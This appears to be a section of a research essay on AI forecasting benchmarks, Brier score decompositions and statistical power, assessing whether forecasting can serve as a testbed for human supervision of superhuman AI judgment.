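The superforecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. So ForecastBench's market questions mainly measure how much a forecaster, human or AI, improves on the market price, and very few forecasters improve on it.

A forecaster can be close to the market price without copying it. Half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the price on those. A better test of independent judgment is to combine a system's forecasts with the market's. If the system only repeats the price, the combination will be no more accurate than the price alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran this test at the investment firm Bridgewater in *AIA Forecaster*, using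 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Their system did slightly worse than the market, but the combination beat the market, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not. The questions were about past events, so their outcomes could have leaked to the system. The researchers built a filter to catch leaks, and the system was also competitive with the market on a modest number of live questions.

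A test by the *Financial Times* was less favorable to AI. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did as well as the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, but this improved their Brier score only slightly. For example, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by 0.006 when the event happens and loses by 0.15 when it doesn't. The sample is also tiny, because the Federal Reserve decides on rates only about eight times a year.

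Trading profits suggest that some AI systems do beat markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to the Hindustan Times. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, although successful traders get more attention than those who lose money. The profit is also compatible with Dominus's results, because a trader bets only where the price looks wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores a forecaster on every question, including the many where the price was already accurate.

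### Which supervisor?

The best AI systems now forecast clearly better than an ordinary person. In ForecastBench's 2024 survey, the public's median forecast was 0.025 worse on the Brier score than the superforecasters' median, and the best systems have since roughly matched the superforecasters. A forecaster who misses the right probability by about 16 percentage points on every question worsens their score by that much on average.

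One member of the public is probably further behind than the survey suggests, because averaging many forecasts removes some of the error. If f̄ is the mean of a group's forecasts, then for any outcome:

Squared error of f̄ = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The mean forecast is 70% and scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts. A system that only matches the group is therefore already better than its average member, and the more the members disagree, the bigger its lead. (The survey used medians, for which this holds only roughly.)

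Results against individual professionals are mixed. In the spring season, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer season, four of the ten did, and the best bot beat the other six. The best of 274 bots will have had some luck, so a typical good bot probably still forecasts less accurately than a typical Pro.

A subject expert may be harder to outperform than a member of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But Alur and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field. An experimenter would therefore have to measure whether an AI forecaster outperforms an expert supervisor.

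Since spring 2026, nobody has found a gap in accuracy between AI forecasters and a team of professionals, and heavily traded markets seem to be slightly more accurate than AI systems on average. So AI forecasters do not yet have superhuman judgment in the sense of reliably beating the best people or teams. How much better than them AI forecasters could become depends on how much of the future anyone can predict.

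Supervision experiments don't necessarily need AI forecasters that beat teams of professionals, since few supervisors can call on ten professionals for three days. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A realistic supervisor is one person with an afternoon, and a system that matches a good team forecasts much better than she does. Experimenters can get a large gap in skill today by choosing such supervisors, and professionals can still check the work, as sandwiching requires.

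Some of this gap comes from the AI doing more research, though. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The writer estimates that an AI does in half an hour research that would take him a week. A supervisor who is behind only because she can't read Amharic will catch up once she has a translation. She is in a much harder position if she has the same facts as the system and weighs them worse, and a Brier score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

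## Calibration and insight in forecast scores

Researchers can split an average Brier score into parts to help test the first doubt about forecasting questions, which is that they reward calibration more than insight.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way to do this in 1973. Sort a forecaster's questions into groups by the probability it stated. Within one group it always said f, and the events happened with frequency o. A share o of the group scored (1 − f)² and the rest scored f², so the group's average score is:

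o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is zero if, for example, 80% of the events given an 80% chance happened. The second is small if nearly all or nearly none of the group's events happened.

Now average over the groups, counting each by its number of questions, and write ō for the overall frequency of events. The average of o² is ō² plus the average of (o − ō)², so the second term averages to ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². This gives:

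Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)²

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

Uncertainty here depends only on how often the events happened, so no forecaster can change it. Refinement, which Murphy called resolution, is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. Real forecasts take many values, so researchers usually group them into ten ranges, which makes the split of the score approximate.

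Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A says 30% on every question. Forecaster B says 80% on 40 questions, of which 24 resolve yes, and 5% on the other 60, of which 6 resolve yes. B is overconfident in both groups, since the events happened 60% and 10% of the time.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
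| A, always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B, 80% and 5% | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.1675 |
| B recalibrated, 60% and 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| B more extreme, 100% and 0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

B's calibration error is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.1)² = 0.0175, and B's refinement is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Anyone with B's record could lower B's Brier score to 0.15 by replacing every 80% forecast with 60% and every 5% forecast with 10%, without knowing anything about the questions.

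So with calibration alone, the best score a forecaster can get is 0.21. The forecaster who knew nothing about Niger and scored 0.09 on its protests was in the same position as A, because the uncertainty of those questions is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A lower score requires refinement. But calibration errors can outweigh the benefit of refinement. If B had said 100% and 0%, B would have scored worse than A despite sorting the questions just as well.

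Even after recalibration, B is on the wrong side of 50% for 22 of the 100 questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight frontier models and found that they did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of its 287 questions. A well-calibrated forecaster with some skill would produce a similar figure, as recalibrated B does, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the agents forecast badly.

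### Bench to the Future 2

The most detailed evidence on AI forecasters comes from Bench to the Future 2, a benchmark that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch present in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, and Liptay and colleagues kept 1,417 of them after removing those with unclear criteria, doubtful outcomes or bad timing.

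When each question was asked, the researchers saved about 10,100 web pages for it, for a total of about 16 million documents. The agents can search and read only this frozen collection, so later pages can't leak the answer and other researchers can repeat a run under the same conditions. A typical agent reads 5 to 20 pages in full, takes five or six minutes and costs at most 50 cents. Models must have a training cutoff before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, showed signs of knowing the outcomes.

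Liptay and colleagues gave four agents a short prompt with no advice on forecasting. The last two columns below compare each agent with the best one, Opus 4.6.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement | Gap to Opus 4.6 | Difference in refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
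| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (xAI) | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Refinement accounts for about half of Gemini's gap, about 80% of GPT-5.4's and all of Grok's. Grok's figures are less comparable because technical failures left it with only 1,300 questions. Grok is the best calibrated of the four agents but the least accurate. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who forecasts the average chance of rain in London every day without looking at the radar. The comparison slightly overstates Grok's weakness, since such a meteorologist would have no refinement and Grok has some.

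The figures imply an uncertainty of about 0.20, the score of a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency, and all four agents beat it. Perfect recalibration would improve Opus's score by only 0.005, less than half its lead over Gemini, and recalibrating all four agents would not change their order. So for these agents, the Brier score mostly measures the ability to tell which events will happen.

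FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells forecasts. The paper also includes the company's own forecaster, which beats all four agents with a score of 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions. The paper lists methods that improve accuracy, such as averaging several runs and supplying forecasts on related questions, but doesn't give the full method.

### The same evidence for every model

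An agent can be better at refinement because it found better evidence or because it weighed the evidence better. To separate these two causes, Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same research summaries, which Bosse and colleagues' agents had gathered earlier, and didn't let the models search.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same evidence | Refinement, own research | Refinement, same evidence | Calibration error, own research | Calibration error, same evidence |
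|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Opus lost its lead, which means much of its advantage had come from its research. The other three models' refinement improved, which suggests that the summaries contained evidence they had failed to find. The gap in refinement between the best and worst models shrank from 0.034 to 0.013. More than half of the original gap therefore seems to have come from searching, although the summaries also reflect an earlier agent's judgment about what to include.

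Calibration matters much more in this test. GPT-5.4 separates events almost as well as Gemini, yet its Brier score is 0.015 worse, and 0.014 of that is calibration error. Replacing its stated probabilities with the observed frequencies would close nearly all of the gap without improving its understanding of any question.

Advice on forecasting also had a large effect. When Gemini got the same summaries with a longer prompt containing forecasting tips, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. The tips contained no news about the questions, but they helped Gemini about as much as Opus's research had helped Opus beat Gemini. Opus, doing its own research, scored 0.131 with either prompt. Model improvements can also matter when the evidence stays fixed. With identical summaries and the longer prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 0.009, a gain that can't have come from searching.

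More research doesn't always improve refinement either. Bosse and colleagues had an agent research and forecast three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 because its calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Its refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research apparently made its forecasts more careful but no better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. With only 500 questions, these estimates are rough.

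### Errors of reasoning

Averages can hide the cases where understanding matters most, so Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to examine 130 of Opus's forecasts. The researchers chose the 5% of questions where Opus scored worst and the 5% where it did worst compared with FutureSearch's own forecaster. The second group guards against hindsight, because another forecaster had done better without knowing the outcome. They also reran Opus and kept only the errors it made both times.

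The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts to be good and found significant reasoning errors in 24. Some errors were in forecasting technique, such as when Opus showed that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too. Others were about people, where Opus misread a leader's incentives or misjudged whether the leader would carry out a stated plan.

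One question was whether a Nigerian university lecturers' union would declare a new national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union was already on a two-week warning strike, which didn't count because it had started on 13 October. Its president had said the next phase would be total, and Opus gave a 72% chance. FutureSearch's forecaster gave 30%, noting that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands and that the union usually allowed a few weeks' grace after a warning strike. The union suspended its action on 22 October and signed an agreement in December. Opus had read the president's remark that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final reasoning.

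The other question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on the circular economy by the end of the year. Opus gave 30% because the house kept scheduling the bill without voting on it. Opus made 17 searches about the bill's number and status, and none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. FutureSearch's forecaster recognised that the government would want the bill passed in time for the summit and gave 70%. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Opus found the information about COP30 but still gave only 35%, so better searching alone did not fix the forecast.

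Insight improved the score in both cases. Opus scored 0.52 on the strike and 0.49 on the bill, while FutureSearch's forecaster scored 0.09 on each. But even if all 24 errors had hurt Opus's score as much as these two, correcting them would improve its average over the whole benchmark by only about 0.007, though that is more than half of the 0.011 by which FutureSearch's forecaster beat it. The experts didn't review Opus's good forecasts, so they could not catch cases where it was right for a bad reason.

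Liptay and colleagues also compared the forecasters' written rationales, using an AI model to rank how prominent ten recommended practices were in each. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three practices in 38% of the rationales from FutureSearch's forecaster and 10% of Opus's. The researchers conclude that better forecasters are more aware of the limits of their knowledge. This is weaker evidence, because FutureSearch's forecaster follows a structure for its rationales that the other agents don't use, and the reasoning it writes down may not be what made it accurate.

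### Bias, information and noise

Another way to analyse forecasting skill is to separate inconsistency from lack of knowledge. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) did this for the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the paper, helped lead the project.

In their model, every event has a total weight of evidence, W, with a variance of 1, and happens if W is above zero. A forecaster works from an imperfect total, F, and doesn't know how it is flawed.

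Bias = mean of F − mean of W

Information = covariance of F and W

Noise = variance of F − covariance of F and W

Bias is a steady lean towards one answer. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested leaned towards yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. Information is the part of the variation in a forecaster's predictions that is related to the outcome, and noise is the rest.

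Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, where forecasters state the chance of two heads. Someone with no information should always say 25% and will average a score of 0.1875. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail, and will average 0.125.

Suppose that a forecaster hears about the first toss and an unrelated third toss, but believes that these are the two that count. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts are based on the same relevant information as those of the person who learned only the first toss, but her average score is 0.25, which is worse than that of someone who knows nothing. Recalibration would bring her to about 0.167, still well short of the other person's 0.125, because her 0% forecasts include both cases where the first toss was heads and cases where it was tails,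 and recalibration can't separate them. So a forecaster can improve its refinement just by becoming more consistent.

The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement in three of the project's comparisons, 30 days before the questions resolved. The figures are percentages of the less accurate group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
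| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |

Noise reduction accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over trained teams, and information accounts for about a fifth. Satopää and colleagues conclude that for top forecasters "discipline may matter more than creativity". The training was meant to remove biases, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

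The superforecasters also had more information than the trained teams (0.60 against 0.44, on a scale where 1 is omniscience). The results depend on the model's assumptions, and any systematic effect the model leaves out may end up in the noise term. However, Satopää and colleagues found that their method recovered the right values from simulated data.

### Averaging and recalibration

If noise is such a large part of the problem, averaging forecasts should help without requiring any new insight. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, this noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But averaging also worsened it by about 0.02, because it pulls forecasts towards 50% and discards some of what only a few people know.

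Recalibration can undo some of this damage. The researchers adjusted the average with a formula fitted to past outcomes, shifting it up or down and making it more or less extreme. This reduced bias and raised the model's estimate of information, although nobody had learned anything new. This works because, if several people have each found different reasons to expect an event, their combined forecast should be more confident than the average of their separate ones. The adjustment sometimes added noise to forecasts made long in advance, probably because the formula had fitted chance patterns in the past data.

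For superforecasters, averaging was about as good as any other method, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the remaining disagreement among superforecasters was noise.

AI forecasters are noisy too. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 38% of them its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. The typical spread was eight percentage points. Averaging the eight runs would remove this variance from the score and improve it by about 0.006 on these questions, which is about as much as Opus could gain from perfect calibration on the whole benchmark.

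Averaging different agents helps more. The mean of four runs, two from Opus and one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4, scored 0.125, while the best single run scored 0.130. The mean's refinement was 0.081, higher than that of any single run, partly because the agents had found different evidence. FutureSearch's own forecaster has the same refinement and beats the simple mean almost entirely because its calibration error is 0.002 instead of 0.007. Its lead over Opus comes mostly from refinement, which an experimenter could have matched by averaging agents.

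Training on outcomes also seems to improve calibration considerably. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b with several proper scoring rules and tested it on 965 new questions. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165, and the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to about 6. Its ability to rank events improved much less. It gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that did not in 72% of pairs before training and 75% after.

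An average gap of 11 points implies a calibration error of at least 0.11² = 0.012. Relabelling the untrained model's forecasts with hindsight would therefore have improved its score to 0.174 or better, more than half of the improvement. Turtel and colleagues also found that models with similar scores had different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

### Where refinement comes from

The evidence so far supports part of the doubt. Calibration and consistency improve forecast scores a lot and are easy to acquire, but the scores of AI agents that do their own research differ mostly because of refinement. The harder problem for oversight is that refinement doesn't necessarily come from insight.

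Suppose half of the 100 questions in the earlier example ask whether an institution will carry out a plan by a deadline, and the answer is yes for 10% of them. The other half are about close contests, and the answer is yes for 50% of them. Forecaster C says 10% for every plan and 50% for every contest, and knows nothing about any particular institution or contestant. C has a refinement of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.17, almost the same as B's score of 0.1675. Nobody could tell from these scores whether B had studied all 100 cases in detail.

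A forecast that Alexander bought from FutureSearch has the same ambiguity. Philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The AI consulted 212 sources in five minutes, gave a 7% chance and explained the obstacles, including the 200 or more viruses that cause colds. If colds don't halve, the forecast will score 0.0049, while someone who gives every ambitious project a 5% chance without reading anything will score 0.0025.

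Choosing the right base rate also takes some skill. Satopää and colleagues suspect that bias is harder to reduce than noise because forecasters have to decide which past events are comparable and then collect data on them. But a supervisor can check this work fairly easily by looking up the same events. The skill also helps little with decisions such as choosing between three research programmes, which may have few useful precedents.

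In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who writes Telling the Future argues that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think. He had expected AI to struggle because it lacks what people learn from living about how things tend to go. He now thinks human forecasters often fall back on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do that analysis, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and explicit calculation. He has a stake in the question through his work with Preseen. If he is right, AI forecasters may become superhuman mainly by being fast and thorough, which would make it harder to use forecasting to study superhuman judgment.

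The same-evidence test gives him some support, because most of the difference in refinement between agents disappeared when they read the same summaries. Bosse and colleagues also treat research and judgment as partly interchangeable. A forecaster can look up how often earthquakes happen instead of relying on intuition, or infer a government's likely actions without finding a statement of its plans.

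But judgment still mattered. Gemini improved from one version to the next on identical evidence, and Opus gave the Brazilian bill only 35% even after finding the decisive fact. The writer says that AI agents sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. Wide search also depends on judging what to search for, as Opus's 17 searches show.

An experimenter testing the supervision of judgment can remove some of the sources of skill other than insight. Averaging several runs of the AI removes much of its noise. Recalibrating both the AI and its supervisor on earlier questions removes most of the advantage of better calibration. Giving both the same documents removes the advantage from searching, and choosing questions of one kind, such as delayed bills in parliaments, stops a forecaster from gaining refinement just by telling one kind of question from another. Any remaining difference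 in refinement is much more likely to reflect insight. Bench to the Future 2 already holds the documents constant, but it compares AI models only with one another, and supervision depends on the gap between a model and a person.

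## How chance limits accuracy and blurs comparisons

Even a perfect forecaster scores badly on some questions, because part of what decides them can't be predicted from the information available at the time. This irreducible uncertainty limits accuracy, so a system that judges far better than people may score only slightly better. It also adds noise to every result, so detecting a slight lead can take many questions.

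### The ceiling on accuracy

Let p be an event's true probability, meaning the best estimate that anyone could make from the information available when forecasts are due. A forecaster who states q expects a Brier score of:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is the expression that makes the Brier score proper, but p is now the true probability instead of the forecaster's belief. The first term is the best expected score anyone can get. The second is the penalty for being wrong about p.

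| True probability | Best expected score | Expected score if 5 points off | Expected score if 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2525 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.2125 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.0925 | 0.10 |

The Brier score squares errors, so modest errors add little to it. If a panel of experts is 10 percentage points off on every question, a system that knows every true probability beats them by only 0.01 on average. Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than that on Bench to the Future 2, but few people would say that Opus has superhuman judgment compared with Gemini.

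Leaderboards don't show the best achievable score, because nobody observes p. In the Brier decomposition, a perfect forecaster has no calibration error and as much refinement as the questions allow, but nobody knows how much that is. Benchmark results only give a bound. FutureSearch's forecaster averaged 0.119 on Bench to the Future 2, so the best possible average there is probably no worse than about 0.12, but it could be 0.11 or 0.03.

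### Whether people are already near it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which few real tasks need. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

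The best measurements on this are in an older paper, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models on thousands of American football and baseball games and 97 films. The football model used three numbers: how often home teams win (58% of the time) and the share of its last 16 games that each team had won. The film model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it. The baseline used no information about the particular game or film. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error, where lower is better).

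| What they predicted | Market | Simple model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Football, chance of a home win | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films, opening revenue (log scale) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The markets beat the simple models by 3% on football margins and 6% on films. Goel and colleagues also checked the football market for obvious mistakes by combining its prediction with information about which teams were playing. The combination was no more accurate than the market alone. They concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

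The gap between the simple model and the two markets remained small when Goel and colleagues looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team. The model's error was 13.5 points, against 13.0 and 13.2 for the markets. They checked these games because sports leagues work hard to make games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries, which could explain the small gap overall.

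The study's bigger limitation for the present question is that it can't show whether information or reasoning nobody used would have improved the forecasts much. A small gap between a market and a crude model shows only that the extra information traders used added little accuracy. There is some evidence that people have mistaken their own limits for limits on what can be predicted. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Someone who had seen only the regular forecasters might have blamed chance for their lower accuracy beyond 60 days.

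### Alexander's estimates of the remaining room

Scott Alexander replied to the 2010 study in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He points out that 3% looks larger when compared with the gains from other information. Going from the baseline to the simple football model, which adds knowledge of the teams' records, cut the error by 0.8 points. Going from the simple model to the market cut it by another 0.4 points, half as much.

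He also argues that geopolitics is much more predictable than sport. The sports markets scored about 0.04 better on the Brier score than someone who always says 50%, while Metaculus's professional forecasters score about 0.13 better. This shows that the football figures can't serve as a limit for geopolitics. But it is weak evidence of how much forecasters could still improve, because some of the 0.13 comes from easy questions, such as whether the US will bomb Canada next month, which anyone can put at 1%. The professionals' remaining score of about 0.12 could come almost entirely from chance or largely from ignorance, and we can't tell which from the 0.13.

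To estimate how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, Metaculus's professionals score about 35 and a perfect score is 100. He places Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an unusually strong record, at 40 to 50. He then asks where AI would score if its final lead over the best people matched one of three earlier advances. He converts each answer into the average probability that the AI would give to events that happen, when a market of skilled forecasters gives them a 50% chance.

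| Advance that AI's lead would match | Highest score | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| From a simple model to a prediction market, as in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From top human chess players to the best chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These figures are very rough. Alexander warns that he guessed some of the reference points and relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. The second estimate seems to use the top of his range for Samotsvety, which comes from the team's own account of its record. If the team's score is 40, as one of his reviewers suggested, its lead over the professionals is 5 points instead of 15, and the same method gives AI a limit of 45. The third estimate also depends on that lead, and on an analogy between chess pieces and forecasts.

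The last column also makes the gains look smaller than they are. Suppose both the market and the AI are well calibrated. The AI could average 54% on events that happen by dividing the markets priced at 50% into two equal groups and correctly giving one a 64% chance and the other 36%. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.23 against the market's 0.25, an improvement nearly as large as the 0.025 gap between the public's median forecast and the superforecasters' in 2024. An average of 62% would correspond to groups at roughly 75% and 25%, and a Brier score improvement of 0.06.

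Alexander puts the chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people at about 70%. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, expects AI forecasters to become only slightly superhuman in the next couple of years. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. But he doesn't think this limit on forecasting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of AI. Results in a children's game of pure luck don't measure a player's intelligence, and Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things.

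If Reeves is right, forecasting is seriously flawed as practice for supervising superhuman judgment. A system could reason vastly better than its supervisor and still forecast only a little better, so the experiment would contain little of the problem it is meant to study.

### How the 2025 prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but by a much smaller margin than when they made it. The professionals' lead over the best bots on Metaculus has almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity on ForecastBench's database questions in June 2026, on its market questions in August and overall in November, but AI systems had probably reached all three by July.

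Both sides should have expected parity at some point. If people are near the ceiling, the bots should now level off at or slightly above the professionals, and if they aren't, the bots should keep improving. Wilson found no statistically significant change between the spring and summer seasons (p = 0.784), which looks a little like levelling off. However, the summer result is compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side. By the method used above, Alexander's three estimates correspond to leads of roughly 4, 6 and 12 points on Metaculus's scale, and only on questions where the professionals would say 50%. So the bots could already have reached his lowest estimate without anyone being able to tell.

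The wording also makes the prediction harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Better calibration and consistency improve forecast scores a lot, so even if an AI won by a clear margin, they could still attribute the win to minor failings.

Writers also disagree about how large a difference in accuracy must be to matter. Goel and colleagues doubt that a few percentage points would matter in politics or business, where a prediction is only one part of a decision that can go wrong in many other ways. Alexander thinks 4 to 12 points would be valuable, because he usually knows already that a probability is between 55% and 75% and consults a market to find out where in that range it falls.

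### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and each event has a true probability of p. One forecaster always states p and the other always states q. On a question with outcome o, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by:

(q − o)² − (p − o)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2o)

On average this difference equals (q − p)², the penalty for error described earlier, but on a single question it can favor either forecaster. If p is 50% and q is 60%, the second forecaster does better by 0.09 when the event happens and worse by 0.11 when it doesn't. The average disadvantage is 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.10, ten times as large. In general, the outcome o has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the standard deviation of the score difference is 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)).

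Averaging over n independent questions divides this standard deviation by √n. Researchers commonly want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and catches a real difference 80% of the time. For that, the true difference has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard deviation of the average. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 2.80² × 4p(1 − p)/(q − p)² ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p)/(q − p)²

| True probability | Stated probability | Independent questions needed |
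|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 785 |
| 50% | 55% | 3,140 |
| 90% | 80% | 283 |
| 90% | 85% | 1,130 |

A supervisor who received one resolved question a day would need more than two years to confirm the error in the first row and nearly nine years to confirm the one in the second, and her AI adviser would be obsolete long before she finished.

She can catch one kind of error sooner by comparing the system's forecasts with how often the events happen. If it gives 60% to events that happen half the time, she needs only about 200 questions to notice. But if it gives 60% both to events with a 50% chance and to as many events with a 70% chance, about 60% of them will happen and the comparison won't reveal the errors.

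Real comparisons are usually harder than those in the table, because neither forecaster knows the true probability. Suppose it is 50%, and one forecaster says 55% while the other says 43%. The first is better by only 0.07² − 0.05² = 0.0024 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is 0.12, so confirming the first forecaster's lead would take about 19,600 questions.

The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about the same war may depend on one general's decision, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question would.

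By this standard, many published comparisons use few questions. Dominus notes that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions carry as much weight in their overall ForecastBench score as their 521 database questions. With 57 toss-up questions, this kind of test would reliably detect only errors of about 37 percentage points or more. Detecting a true lead as large as the 1.25 points that the professionals on Metaculus had in spring would take roughly fifty times as many questions as the summer season had.

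Larger question sets can rank forecasters more reliably. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, which fits the formula. The company tested its own set of 1,499 by drawing 10,000 random samples from it and ranking the models on each. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of samples. Their average scores were 0.134 and 0.149, and the test included no human forecasters. A person and a system of nearly equal skill would be much harder to rank.

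When many forecasters are tested, some will look good by luck. In Dominus's test against the market price, 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would have appeared to beat it significantly, and two did before correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment points out that the first ForecastBench questions to resolve are mostly short-term ones from databases, so early results can also come from an unrepresentative sample.

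A supervisor of mathematics or programming can learn something definite from a single case. One invalid step refutes a proof, however plausible the rest looks, and a program that crashes on a valid input has a bug. But one failed 90% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, because even a perfect forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten.

### Training on noisy outcomes

The same noise affects training, because each event provides only one outcome to learn from. When a die lands on six, a forecaster who said a six was certain gets a better reward than one who correctly said 17%. Generating more forecasts for the same roll doesn't help, because the same result determines all their rewards.

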